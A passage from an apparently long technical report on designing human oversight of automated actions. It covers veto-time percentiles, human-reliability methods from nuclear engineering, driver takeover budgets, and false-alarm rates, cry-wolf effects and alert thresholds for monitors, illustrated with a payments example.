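The company barely meets the 5% target. To reach 1%, it would have to make its supervisors a third faster or lengthen the hold by 26 seconds.

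### Time required and time available

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation to estimate whether a control-room crew will act before an accident damages the reactor. They ask how likely it is that the time required exceeds the time available:

P(late) = P(T_required > T_available)

One widely used version is HCR/ORE, short for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments. Kohlhepp (2005), a thesis on how analysts apply such methods, traces it to a 1990 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. The study recorded real crews in simulators as they dealt with 40 accident scenarios, and researchers adjusted a hypothesised curve to fit the results. The formula is:

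P(non-response) = 1 − Φ[ln(T_w ÷ T_½) ÷ σ]

T_w is the time available for noticing and deciding, T_½ is the crew's median response time, and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. With T_w = 55 seconds, T_½ = 20 seconds and σ = 0.6, the answer is again 4.6%. Plotting this probability against the time available gives a time-reliability curve.

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on reactor fires shows how much subtracting delays can matter. Analysts start with the time until damage becomes irreversible. They subtract the delay before the crew's cue, then the time for hands-on work, including any travel and putting on special gear. If the crew has to work through the fire procedures first, that typically takes another 30 minutes.

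The same guidance lists average values of σ between 0.38 and 0.77, depending on the type of reactor and the kind of action. (The highest value rests on a single data point.) A newer method, set out in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), offers 0.28 for control-room actions when analysts have no better data. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding weak points in control-room interfaces, adopts that figure. The choice of σ makes an enormous difference. With the median still at 20 seconds and the window at 55, the share of late vetoes would be:

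- 0.015% with σ = 0.28
- 0.4% with σ = 0.38
- 4.6% with σ = 0.6
- 9% with σ = 0.77

The nuclear figures are not quite comparable, because σ in HCR/ORE describes only the time spent noticing and deciding, while the 0.28 describes the whole task, including hands-on work that may vary less. But the list shows why a company should not borrow its σ from another field, since two teams with the same median but different σ could differ 600-fold in how often they are late.

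IDHEAS-ECA also allows for variation in the time available. A tank may be fuller than usual when a leak starts, or more pumps may be drawing from it. The general formula takes each possible time available, multiplies its probability density by the chance that the crew needs longer, and adds up the results:

P(late) = ∫ [1 − F_required(t)] × f_available(t) dt

In the NRC's worked example, crews need 20 minutes at the median and 24 at the 95th percentile. The time available is 30 minutes at the median and 35 at the 95th percentile. If analysts treat the 30 minutes as fixed, the probability of being late is 0.013%. If they let it vary, the probability rises to 0.29%, about 22 times as much, because a slow crew may coincide with a short window. Modeling the time available with a Weibull distribution instead of a lognormal raises the probability to 2.5%. The assumed shape of the tail can therefore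 affect the result as much as any measured value.

The correction is smaller for the payments company because its veto times already vary so much that some extra variation in the window adds little. If the veto window has a median of 55 seconds and a σ of 0.2, the two spreads combine to √(0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.63, and the late share rises from 4.6% to 5.5%.

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that any single figure for the time required, including the mean, the 95th percentile and the maximum, can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. A p95 just inside the veto window shows that about 5% of vetoes are late, but not whether they are late by a second or an hour. That difference matters to a company considering a longer hold.

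Two other features of the NRC's method also apply to software. The method measures the time required until the plant reaches the safe condition, and cooling a reactor takes far longer than starting to cool it. It also adds a separate probability that the crew makes a mistake despite having enough time, which no speed target can account for.

### How many veto times are enough?

Expert estimates are a poor substitute for measurements. Kohlhepp reports that experts' timings often prove wrong when someone watches a crew in a simulator. But estimating a high percentile takes many measurements, and a short derivation shows how many.

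Suppose a company times n vetoes and states that the true p95 is no higher than the slowest of them. The statement is false only if all n vetoes happened to be faster than the true p95. Each veto has a 95% chance of that, so if the vetoes are independent, the chance for all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

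The company needs 59 vetoes. For p99 it needs 299 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up), and for p99.9 it needs 2,995.

If all 59 vetoes arrive within the 55-second window, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its vetoes do. If even one is late, 59 observations are too few to support that claim. A plan that allows for one late veto needs 93 observations for p95 and 473 for p99. The company has to choose its plan before it sees the results.

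This test is hard to pass. The team in the example meets the 5% target, since only 4.6% of its vetoes are late, yet it has a 6% chance of getting through 59 vetoes without a late one. Even a team that is late on 1% of its vetoes would fail almost half the time. To pass reliably, a company must be much better than its target or collect far more data than the minimum.

At 10 bad payments a day, collecting 299 vetoes takes a month. For an alert that occurs twice a month, it would take more than 12 years, so the company would have to rely on drills. The vetoes should also come from many people and many days. Three hundred vetoes by one tired supervisor in one week are not independent, and they are weak evidence of how quickly other supervisors veto.

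A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate of p95 is. With 100 vetoes, the number faster than the true p95 will be between 90 and 98 about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for p95 therefore runs from the 90th fastest veto to the 99th. In the payments example, those would typically take about 42 and 69 seconds. The 55-second window lies between them, so 100 vetoes are too few to determine whether the team meets a p95 target.

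Fitting a lognormal curve to the data gives a narrower interval, but that interval is reliable only if the curve is right about the slowest cases, and the company has seen few of those. If nobody is at the desk for 1% of alerts, lengthening the hold to 86 seconds would leave about 2% of vetoes late instead of 1%. A faster median would not prevent the late vetoes caused by absences.

### Missing times and mixed shifts

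Statisticians call a time "censored" if they know only that it exceeds some value. In the earlier set of 100 drills, the eight non-responses are censored at 55 seconds. The interval for p95 is still valid because it depends only on the order of the times. It runs from the 90th fastest veto, which the company timed, to an unknown time beyond 55 seconds. To fit a curve to the times, the company should use the exact time of each completed veto and, for each non-response, the probability that a veto takes longer than the window.

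Leaving out the non-responses can make a target impossible to miss. In the lognormal example, dropping every veto that takes more than 55 seconds lowers p99 from 80.8 to 52 seconds. The remaining times are all under 55 seconds, so p99 will be too, however many bad payments go through.

Veto times can differ between shifts, and averaging the shifts' 95th percentiles can give the wrong p95 for all vetoes. The NRC lists time of day, hours already worked and differences between crews among the factors that change the time required. If the day shift handles 900 alerts with a median veto time of 15 seconds and the night shift handles 100 with a median of 40, both with σ = 0.6, their 95th percentiles are 40 and 107 seconds. The average of the two is 74 seconds, or 47 if weighted by the number of alerts, but the p95 of all 1,000 veto times is 52 seconds.

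Percentiles cannot be averaged because each depends on how all the times in its group are spread out, but counts can be added. About 14 of the day shift's vetoes and 30 of the night shift's take longer than 55 seconds, for a total of 44 in 1,000, or 4.4%. The company therefore meets a 5% target even though almost a third of the night shift's vetoes come too late. This is the reason to set a target for each shift and to keep the individual times so that anyone can combine them correctly.

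Load tests can also leave out long waits, an error that software engineers call "coordinated omission". Suppose a company wants to know how a supervisor copes with one alert a minute. Its test program sends an alert, waits for the answer and only then sends the next. The supervisor answers 99 alerts in 10 seconds each but is called away during another and takes 20 minutes to answer it. The program sends no other alerts during that wait, so it records only one slow answer in 100, and p95 and even p99 are 10 seconds.

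In live work, alerts would have kept arriving during the absence. Twenty would have been waiting when the supervisor returned, and a few more would have arrived before the queue cleared. With each answer taking 10 seconds, 24 of the 100 alerts would have waited a minute or more, and p95 would be 16 minutes. To avoid the error, the test should send alerts on a fixed schedule, even if the supervisor hasn't answered the previous one, and time each alert from when it was due.

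### Fixed and adaptive time budgets in driving

Driving researchers have directly tested how much time to give people to take over from an automated car. Their equivalent of the veto window is the time budget, which runs from the takeover request until the car reaches the situation it cannot handle. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*.

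The experiments do not agree on a figure. Liang and colleagues compare 11 studies that tested time budgets from 2 to 60 seconds and recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. The studies used different drivers and situations, and they also used different criteria for a sufficient budget. One study recommended 10 seconds for takeovers that were both safe and efficient, while in another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15. Vehicle speed also affects the result. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

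On average, takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets were 6 seconds longer. The driver needs the extra time to get the car around the obstacle after taking the wheel. The ratio of budget to takeover time does not apply to the payments company, because a confirmed cancellation ends the danger from a bad payment.

A fixed time budget is too short for some drivers and longer than others need, so Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They derived the buffer from the simulator study at Delft, in which 57 drivers had 7 seconds for each takeover and said afterwards how much more or less time they would have liked. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average difference between the budget and the time drivers wanted was 13% smaller with this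 rule than with a fixed 7 seconds.

That is modest support, because none of the participants drove with an adaptive budget. Most wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 might also have closed part of the gap. The rule also, oddly, gives 9.35 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds but only about 8.3 to one who is very slightly slower. Every driver in the study took over without an accident, so the buffer reflects what people find comfortable more than what they need to be safe.

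To meet a percentile target, an adaptive hold should multiply the predicted time rather than add the same buffer to every prediction, because slower tasks usually vary more as well. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.6, p99 is about four times the median. Suppose supervisors take a median of 10 seconds to recognise a duplicate invoice and 40 seconds to recognise a forgery. The veto windows would have to be about 40 and 162 seconds to keep late vetoes to 1%. If the company instead added the 30-second buffer that suits duplicates to both medians, more than 17% of the vetoes on forgeries would come too late.

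### What the UN rules require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets technical rules for vehicles that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which took effect in January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while the driver does something else. When such a car needs the driver to take over again, it issues a "transition demand", and the regulation requires any built-in screen the driver is using for other activities to switch off at once.

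If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the start of the demand, except after a severe failure. The regulation thus guarantees the driver a minimum time to respond but sets no target for how fast the driver must be. The 10-second minimum is the same for every driver and at every speed. The regulation originally applied only up to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in the same time.

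The main difference from the payments example is that the car stops if the driver responds too late. A stationary car is dangerous on a motorway, but usually less so than a collision, whereas the money is gone if the payments supervisor is late. A system that stops by default can therefore tolerate a larger share of late responses than one that goes ahead.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, its first regulation for fully driverless systems. It covers cars, buses and lorries. The manufacturer must make a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The final changes before adoption included amendments to the fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

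Some automated vehicles will still rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators to make this role clear and not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise. A manufacturer that relies on such a person would presumably have to compare, in its safety case, the time needed to take over with the time available. This would be more work than providing a standard ten seconds, but the comparison would have to account for the slowest users.

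### Faster people or a longer hold?

The payments company can cut its late vetoes from 4.6% to 1% in several ways. The least attractive is to ask supervisors to lower their median time from 20 to 13.6 seconds. They would have to spend about a third less time on every alert, including the nine in ten they already handle comfortably, and the easiest way to do that is to check the invoice less carefully.

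Working on the slow cases makes more sense. If the median stayed at 20 seconds but σ fell from 0.6 to 0.43, p99 would fit the window. The company could page a second supervisor whenever the first had not vetoed within 30 seconds. This would interrupt a second person for a quarter of the alerts. If the second supervisor were equally fast and the two supervisors' delays were unrelated, the share of late vetoes would fall to about 1.6%. The second page would help a lot when the first supervisor is away from the desk, but only a little when the invoice is hard to judge.

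The company can lengthen the hold to 86 seconds by changing a setting, without requiring anything of the supervisors. The longer hold delays payments, but only flagged ones need it. The monitor's result is ready after 5 seconds, so the company could release unflagged payments sooner than it does now, but staff would then have less time to spot a bad payment that the monitor has missed.

People tend to use extra time when they have it, as drivers do. If the longer hold raised the median from 20 to 22 seconds, 1.5% of vetoes would be late instead of 1%, so the company should measure veto times again after the change and may have to lengthen the hold a second time. Where the process allows it, a longer hold is still usually the better first step, because the company can set its length exactly but has only limited control over how fast its staff respond.

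For the largest transfers, even one late veto in a thousand is too many. Showing that either change meets that standard would take 2,995 vetoes with none late, which is impractical. The company should instead hold these payments until someone approves them, as Raftari recommends for consequential actions.

When a car is approaching an obstacle or a tank is filling with liquid, there is no hold to lengthen, so designers can gain time only by detecting the problem earlier, for example by setting the tank's alarm at a lower level. An earlier alarm is based on less evidence, so more of the alerts that reach the operator will be false.

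## What false-alarm rate can operators work with?

How well operators cope with false alerts depends mainly on the share of their alerts that are true. When bad actions are rare, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts.

### False alarms per action, per alert and per hour

In the payments example, 10 of the day's 10,000 payments are bad. Suppose the monitor flags 9 of them, along with 1% of the 9,990 harmless payments, or about 100. People call each of the figures in this table a "false-alarm rate".

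| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per harmless action | 100 ÷ 9,990 | 1% |
| False alerts per alert | 100 ÷ 109 | 92% |
| False alerts per hour, day and night | 100 ÷ 24 | about 4 |

The 1% false-alarm rate, as defined earlier, is useful for comparing monitors because it does not change with the number of bad payments. The supervisor, however, notices that 92% of the alerts are false and that about four false alerts arrive every hour.

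Research papers use "false alarm rate" and similar terms for different figures. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses the term for the share of alerts that are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams sort their alerts, defines "false positive rate" as the share of benign alerts that the analyst wrongly labels malicious, which measures the analyst's performance rather than the monitor's.

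At a given false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms an hour depends on how many decisions the monitor makes. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hazards a driver cannot see and judges each short stretch of sound separately. When its designers allowed false alarms in 1% of the harmless stretches, it produced 58 an hour. Allowing 2% gave 107, and allowing 5% gave 262. These figures are rough because the designers had only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, so 58 an hour represents six alarms. At 1%, this system gave about one false alarm a minute, compared with one every 15 minutes for the payments monitor.

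### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, separates a monitor's sensitivity from its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the monitor distinguishes bad actions from harmless ones. The threshold is how much evidence it needs before it raises an alert.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses with glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so any reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats 30 or more as a sign of disease will alarm some healthy patients and miss some sick ones. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch more sick patients but also alarm more healthy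 ones.

The payments monitor can work the same way by giving each payment a suspicion score. In the standard model, the scores of harmless payments and of bad payments form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, as in the percentile formula. A very good monitor, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern explosives detectors for cabin baggage have hit rates of 75% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 20%, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 2.

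If the company raises the threshold on the same monitor until the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, z(hit rate) falls to 3.61 − 3.09 = 0.52, which corresponds to a hit rate of 70%.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| True alerts a day | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts a day | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 41% |
| Bad payments missed a day | 1 | 3 |

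The strict threshold removes 90 false alerts a day but lets two more bad payments through. To keep the hit rate at 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would need a better monitor, with a d′ of 4.37. Real scores may not follow bell curves, particularly at the extremes, so before choosing a threshold, the company should count how many past payments each option would have flagged.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

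The ratio of true to false alerts is the product of two other ratios:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = (bad actions ÷ harmless actions) × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

With the lenient threshold, the monitor flags bad payments at 90 times the rate of harmless ones. But there are 999 harmless payments for every bad one, so it gives only about 9 true alerts for every 100 false ones (90 ÷ 999 ≈ 0.09). If one payment in ten were bad, the same monitor would give 10 true alerts for every false one, and 91% of its alerts would be true.

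The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alert without considering how rare the event is. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusions in 2000. The problem persists. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures showing that between 85% and 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid, and a 2023 survey by the vendor Vectra AI in which security teams said 83% of their alerts were false.

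Improving an agent therefore makes each alert about it less likely to be true. If the company's developers cut bad payments from ten a day to one, the unchanged monitor would still raise about 100 false alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be true.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how rare bad actions are and on what each kind of error costs. Let V be what the company gains by flagging a bad payment instead of missing it, and K what it loses by flagging a harmless one. Flagging a payment is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

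P(bad, given the score) × V > P(harmless, given the score) × K

Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence changes a probability, turns this into a threshold on the likelihood ratio. This is how many times likelier the score would be for a bad payment than for a harmless one. The company should flag a payment when

likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) ÷ P(bad)] × [K ÷ V]

Swets and his co-authors trace the rule to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. For the payments company, the first bracket is 999. If missing a bad payment costs as much as 150 needless checks, the threshold is 999 ÷ 150 = 6.7, almost exactly that of the lenient setting. The next table gives the best setting for other costs.

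| Cost of missing one bad payment | Best false-alarm rate | Bad payments flagged | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 needless checks | 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 10 |
| 150 needless checks | 1% | 9 of 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 needless checks | 3.6% | 9.6 of 10 | 356 |

A company that adopts a 0.1% target because it sounds rigorous is treating one missed forged invoice as about as bad as ten needless checks. Some designers fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and then maximise the hit rate within it, as in *Evidence of Absence*. That makes sense when people's attention is scarce, but it ignores how much harm a miss does.

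Intuition is a poor guide to choosing a false-alarm rate. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes the conflicting demands on airport baggage screeners. They should flag a bag on slight evidence because missing a bomb would be so harmful, but they should also demand strong evidence because bombs are so rare. Landy cites research suggesting that people choose thresholds badly when one outcome is far more common than the other.

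The rule treats every flagged bad payment as caught, but the company catches one only if the supervisor acts on the alert. Suppose the supervisor acts on every true alert at the strict threshold and so stops seven bad payments a day. The lenient threshold produces nine true alerts a day, but 92% of all its alerts are false. It is better only if the supervisor still acts on at least 78% of the true alerts.

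### Slow responses and ignored alerts

People who have had many false alarms may respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Getty, Swets and colleagues measured this effect in a laboratory in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995). Participants did a tracking task while an automated detector occasionally warned them of danger. The experimenters rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings, and varied the share of warnings that were true.

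Participants mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but most responses were slow when only 25% were true. When the share of true warnings was middling to low, response times fell into a quick cluster and a slow one, with few in between.

Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer, so the 39% figure reflects those incentives rather than a limit of human patience. A larger penalty for slow responses would probably have moved the change to a lower share. The participants roughly followed the cost rule, but applied it to their own time.

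Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, for example responding to roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. About 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

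Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a mistake if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, responding to every one is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017) describes matching as well documented in many kinds of repeated choice. One explanation it discusses is that people look for patterns in random sequences. A payments supervisor who matched at the lenient threshold would act on 8% of alerts and stop fewer than one bad payment a day.

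People can also trust a warning too much. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was and kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment.

### What changes when people can check

The students in the alarm experiment had to guess whether an alarm was real, but a payments supervisor can check by opening the invoice. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants in total, that tested how much being able to check matters.

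The participants, all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. An automatic quality control system marked each container green or red, and participants had five seconds to let it pass or send it for rework, while also doing sums to order chemicals. The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every condition. Manzey and colleagues changed only the share of faulty containers, from roughly 5% to 82%, which raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. Participants practised with feedback, and the experimenters then told them the true figures. The table shows what they did when only 10% of the alarms were true.

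| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Behaviour when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Acted on about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms |

Participants who could not check the alarms acted on nearly every one when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 participants in groups where 50% or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and 3 acted on nearly all.

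Being able to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. Nobody ignored nearly all the alarms, even when 90% were false, and 98% of that group's decisions about alarms were correct. When 30% were false, only 82% of decisions were correct, because participants more often acted without checking. Checking took time from the other task, and participants in the three groups with the fewest true alarms placed about 19% fewer orders than similar groups in the first experiment.

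Making the check almost twice as long hardly changed this, but adding a third task did. When 10% of alarms were true, 3 of the 12 participants in the fourth experiment ignored more than nine in ten alarms. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. A busy operator may therefore ignore alerts they would check on a quiet day, so the acceptable share of false alerts depends on the workload.

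The participants were students in short sessions who lost a few points for a mistake. Supervisors who receive alerts that are 92% false for months could well become less willing to check them, and the experiments were too short to test this.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* used a task closer to office work. Most of the 52 participants were recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, and 51 were included in the analysis. They played junior security analysts who sorted alerts about "impossible travel", such as a user logging in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later. A guide explained how to recognise innocent causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. Both groups saw 50 alerts, of which half were false for one group and 86% for the other. Participants were not told the proportion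 of false alerts or whether their answers were right.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated to a senior analyst | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were true | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% in the share of escalations that were correct comes from the second group having fewer true alerts to find, although the paper treats it as a loss of accuracy. The typical participant in the 50% group escalated about a fifth of the false alerts. If the other group, which had only seven true alerts, had judged each alert equally well, about 39% of its escalations would have been correct.

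The slowdown is better evidence of harm. Participants took an average of 21.4 seconds per alert when 86% were false, compared with 15.6 seconds when half were. If false alerts slowed the payments supervisor in the same proportion, the median time-to-veto would rise from 20 to 27 seconds, and the share of vetoes missing the 55-second window would rise from 4.6% to about 12%. Targets for speed and false alarms therefore have to be set together.

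### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Field data from air traffic control seem to contradict laboratory findings. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true ones, or more aircraft losing their required separation. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres.

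One reason for the difference may be that these alerts were fairly reliable. Even at the worst centre, 42% were true, which is above the 39% at which participants still responded quickly in Getty's experiment. No centre in the study had a rate as low as 8%, so the study cannot show whether controllers would cope with that rate.

Controllers can also see the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert was a backup to their own judgement. This is closer to the second chemical-plant experiment, in which participants could check, than to the first. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but were less inclined to act on its alerts. Training and the consequences of a collision presumably matter too, but the study did not separate their effects from those of other factors.

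A controller who does nothing after an alert has not necessarily ignored it. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most of the alerts it examined received no response, and many were very brief. An alert may also continue after the controller has dealt with the problem, because the software has not recognised the solution. Such an alert probably damages trust less than one with no visible cause.

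In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months. Only two were valid, so 99.4% were false. In 229 cases, the software had plotted one aircraft twice because it failed to merge two sources of position data. In another 29, there was no aircraft.

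Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they suppressed it. The researchers found no resulting incidents. But there was only about one alert a day, so checking took little time, and the controllers had other tools that warned them of conflicts earlier. They may also be less careful in practice than they reported. With so few real conflicts, nobody can tell whether the 27% would have suppressed a true alert. The better remedy in this case was to fix the duplicate aircraft, which would remove most of the false alerts without missing any real conflicts.

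### Do false alarms or misses do more harm?

Researchers disagree about whether designers should first avoid false alarms or misses. The debate uses Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it does not. On this account, false alarms weaken compliance, while misses weaken reliance and lead people to watch the raw data themselves, which leaves less time for other work.

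Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, favour accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, to simulate flying, while a display warned them of approaching aircraft. With a simple on-off alert, the system made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the next. With the second setting, the pilots complied less readily with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task.

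That result is weak evidence about rare hazards, because more than half of the approaching aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course. Quadrupling the ratio of false alarms to misses lowered the share of alerts that were true only from 78% to 72%. In the payments example, changing the threshold lowers that share from 41% to 8%. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when false alarms are fairly infrequent.

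The chemical-plant experiments also suggest that a few misses can have a large effect on how often people check. When the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, participants in the second experiment went from checking none of the green lights to checking about 40%. With the extra task, they checked only about 9%.

Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alerts that were true, people acted on about 7 percentage points more of the alerts without checking. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of silences that were correct, they accepted about 9 points more of the silences. Misses affected checking more than false alarms did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it only weakly supports the view that misses matter more.

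The effect that misses had in the laboratory would hardly arise for the payments supervisor. At the lenient threshold, 99.99% of unflagged payments are harmless, compared with 99.97% at the strict one. The supervisor wouldn't notice this difference in daily work, and so would trust the monitor equally at both settings when it raised no alert. A harmful payment that the monitor misses is lost unless a later audit finds it, whereas a false alert takes up only about 20 seconds, as long as the supervisor keeps checking properly. The lenient threshold is therefore better for this company while its supervisor has time to check the alerts, but worse once the supervisor starts to skip them.

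A wrong alarm can also draw an operator's attention away from a real threat. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 professional airport screeners, and analysed 99, with a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious areas of an X-ray image. Two groups each had 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones. In one group, the wrong alarms fell on harmless bags. In the other, they fell on bags that held a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and those screeners missed more knives. The share of correct alarms was 60% in both groups, so the difference came from where the wrong alarms directed the screeners' attention. A payments monitor could cause a similar error by highlighting an unusual amount on an invoice when the forged part is the account number.

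### Setting a target

A company that wants a certain share of true alerts can work out the false-alarm rate it needs by rearranging the earlier formula:

false-alarm rate = hit rate × (bad actions ÷ harmless actions) × (false alerts per true alert)

For 40% of alerts to be true, there can be 1.5 false alerts for each true one. With a hit rate of 90%, the payments monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.9 × (10 ÷ 9,990) × 1.5 = 0.135%. A company with one bad payment a day instead of ten would need a rate ten times lower. So no single false-alarm rate can be the standard for every supervised system. Any target also needs a minimum hit rate, since a monitor can always reduce false alerts by flagging less.

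The experiments suggest that when operators cannot check alerts, many start to ignore them once roughly half or more are false. Manzey and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to leave the decision to people who cannot check. When most alerts are true, operators will follow them anyway, so the response can be automatic. When most are false but a miss would be disastrous, operators should be required to respond every time, as airline pilots are with collision warnings. Operators who can check alerts within seconds and are not overloaded may cope when only about 10% to 30% are true, though the evidence comes from short sessions.

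The company could use both the lenient and strict thresholds. About 17 payments a day exceed the strict threshold, and 7 of them are bad. The company could hold all 17 until someone approves them. Another 92 payments a day fall between the two thresholds. Only 2 of them are bad, and all 92 could stay under the ordinary 60-second veto. Swets and colleagues suggest graded thresholds like these when several responses are available.

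Experiments that show operators how likely an alert is to be true have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level of alert. In Schuler's experiments, participants who knew the likelihoods adapted their behaviour slightly faster than those who did not. The payments company would gain more from handling the two groups differently than from labelling them, because a supervisor who neglected the less suspicious group would let through at most two bad payments a day instead of nine. That group would still account for 92 of the day's 109 alerts, and someone would need time to check them.

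## How many alerts can one operator handle?

One person can deal with only so many alerts, even if every alert is true. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had been overloaded with alarms for five hours, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Researchers later estimated from simulator training that handling an alarm takes 49 seconds on average. At that rate, the two operators could have handled about 27.

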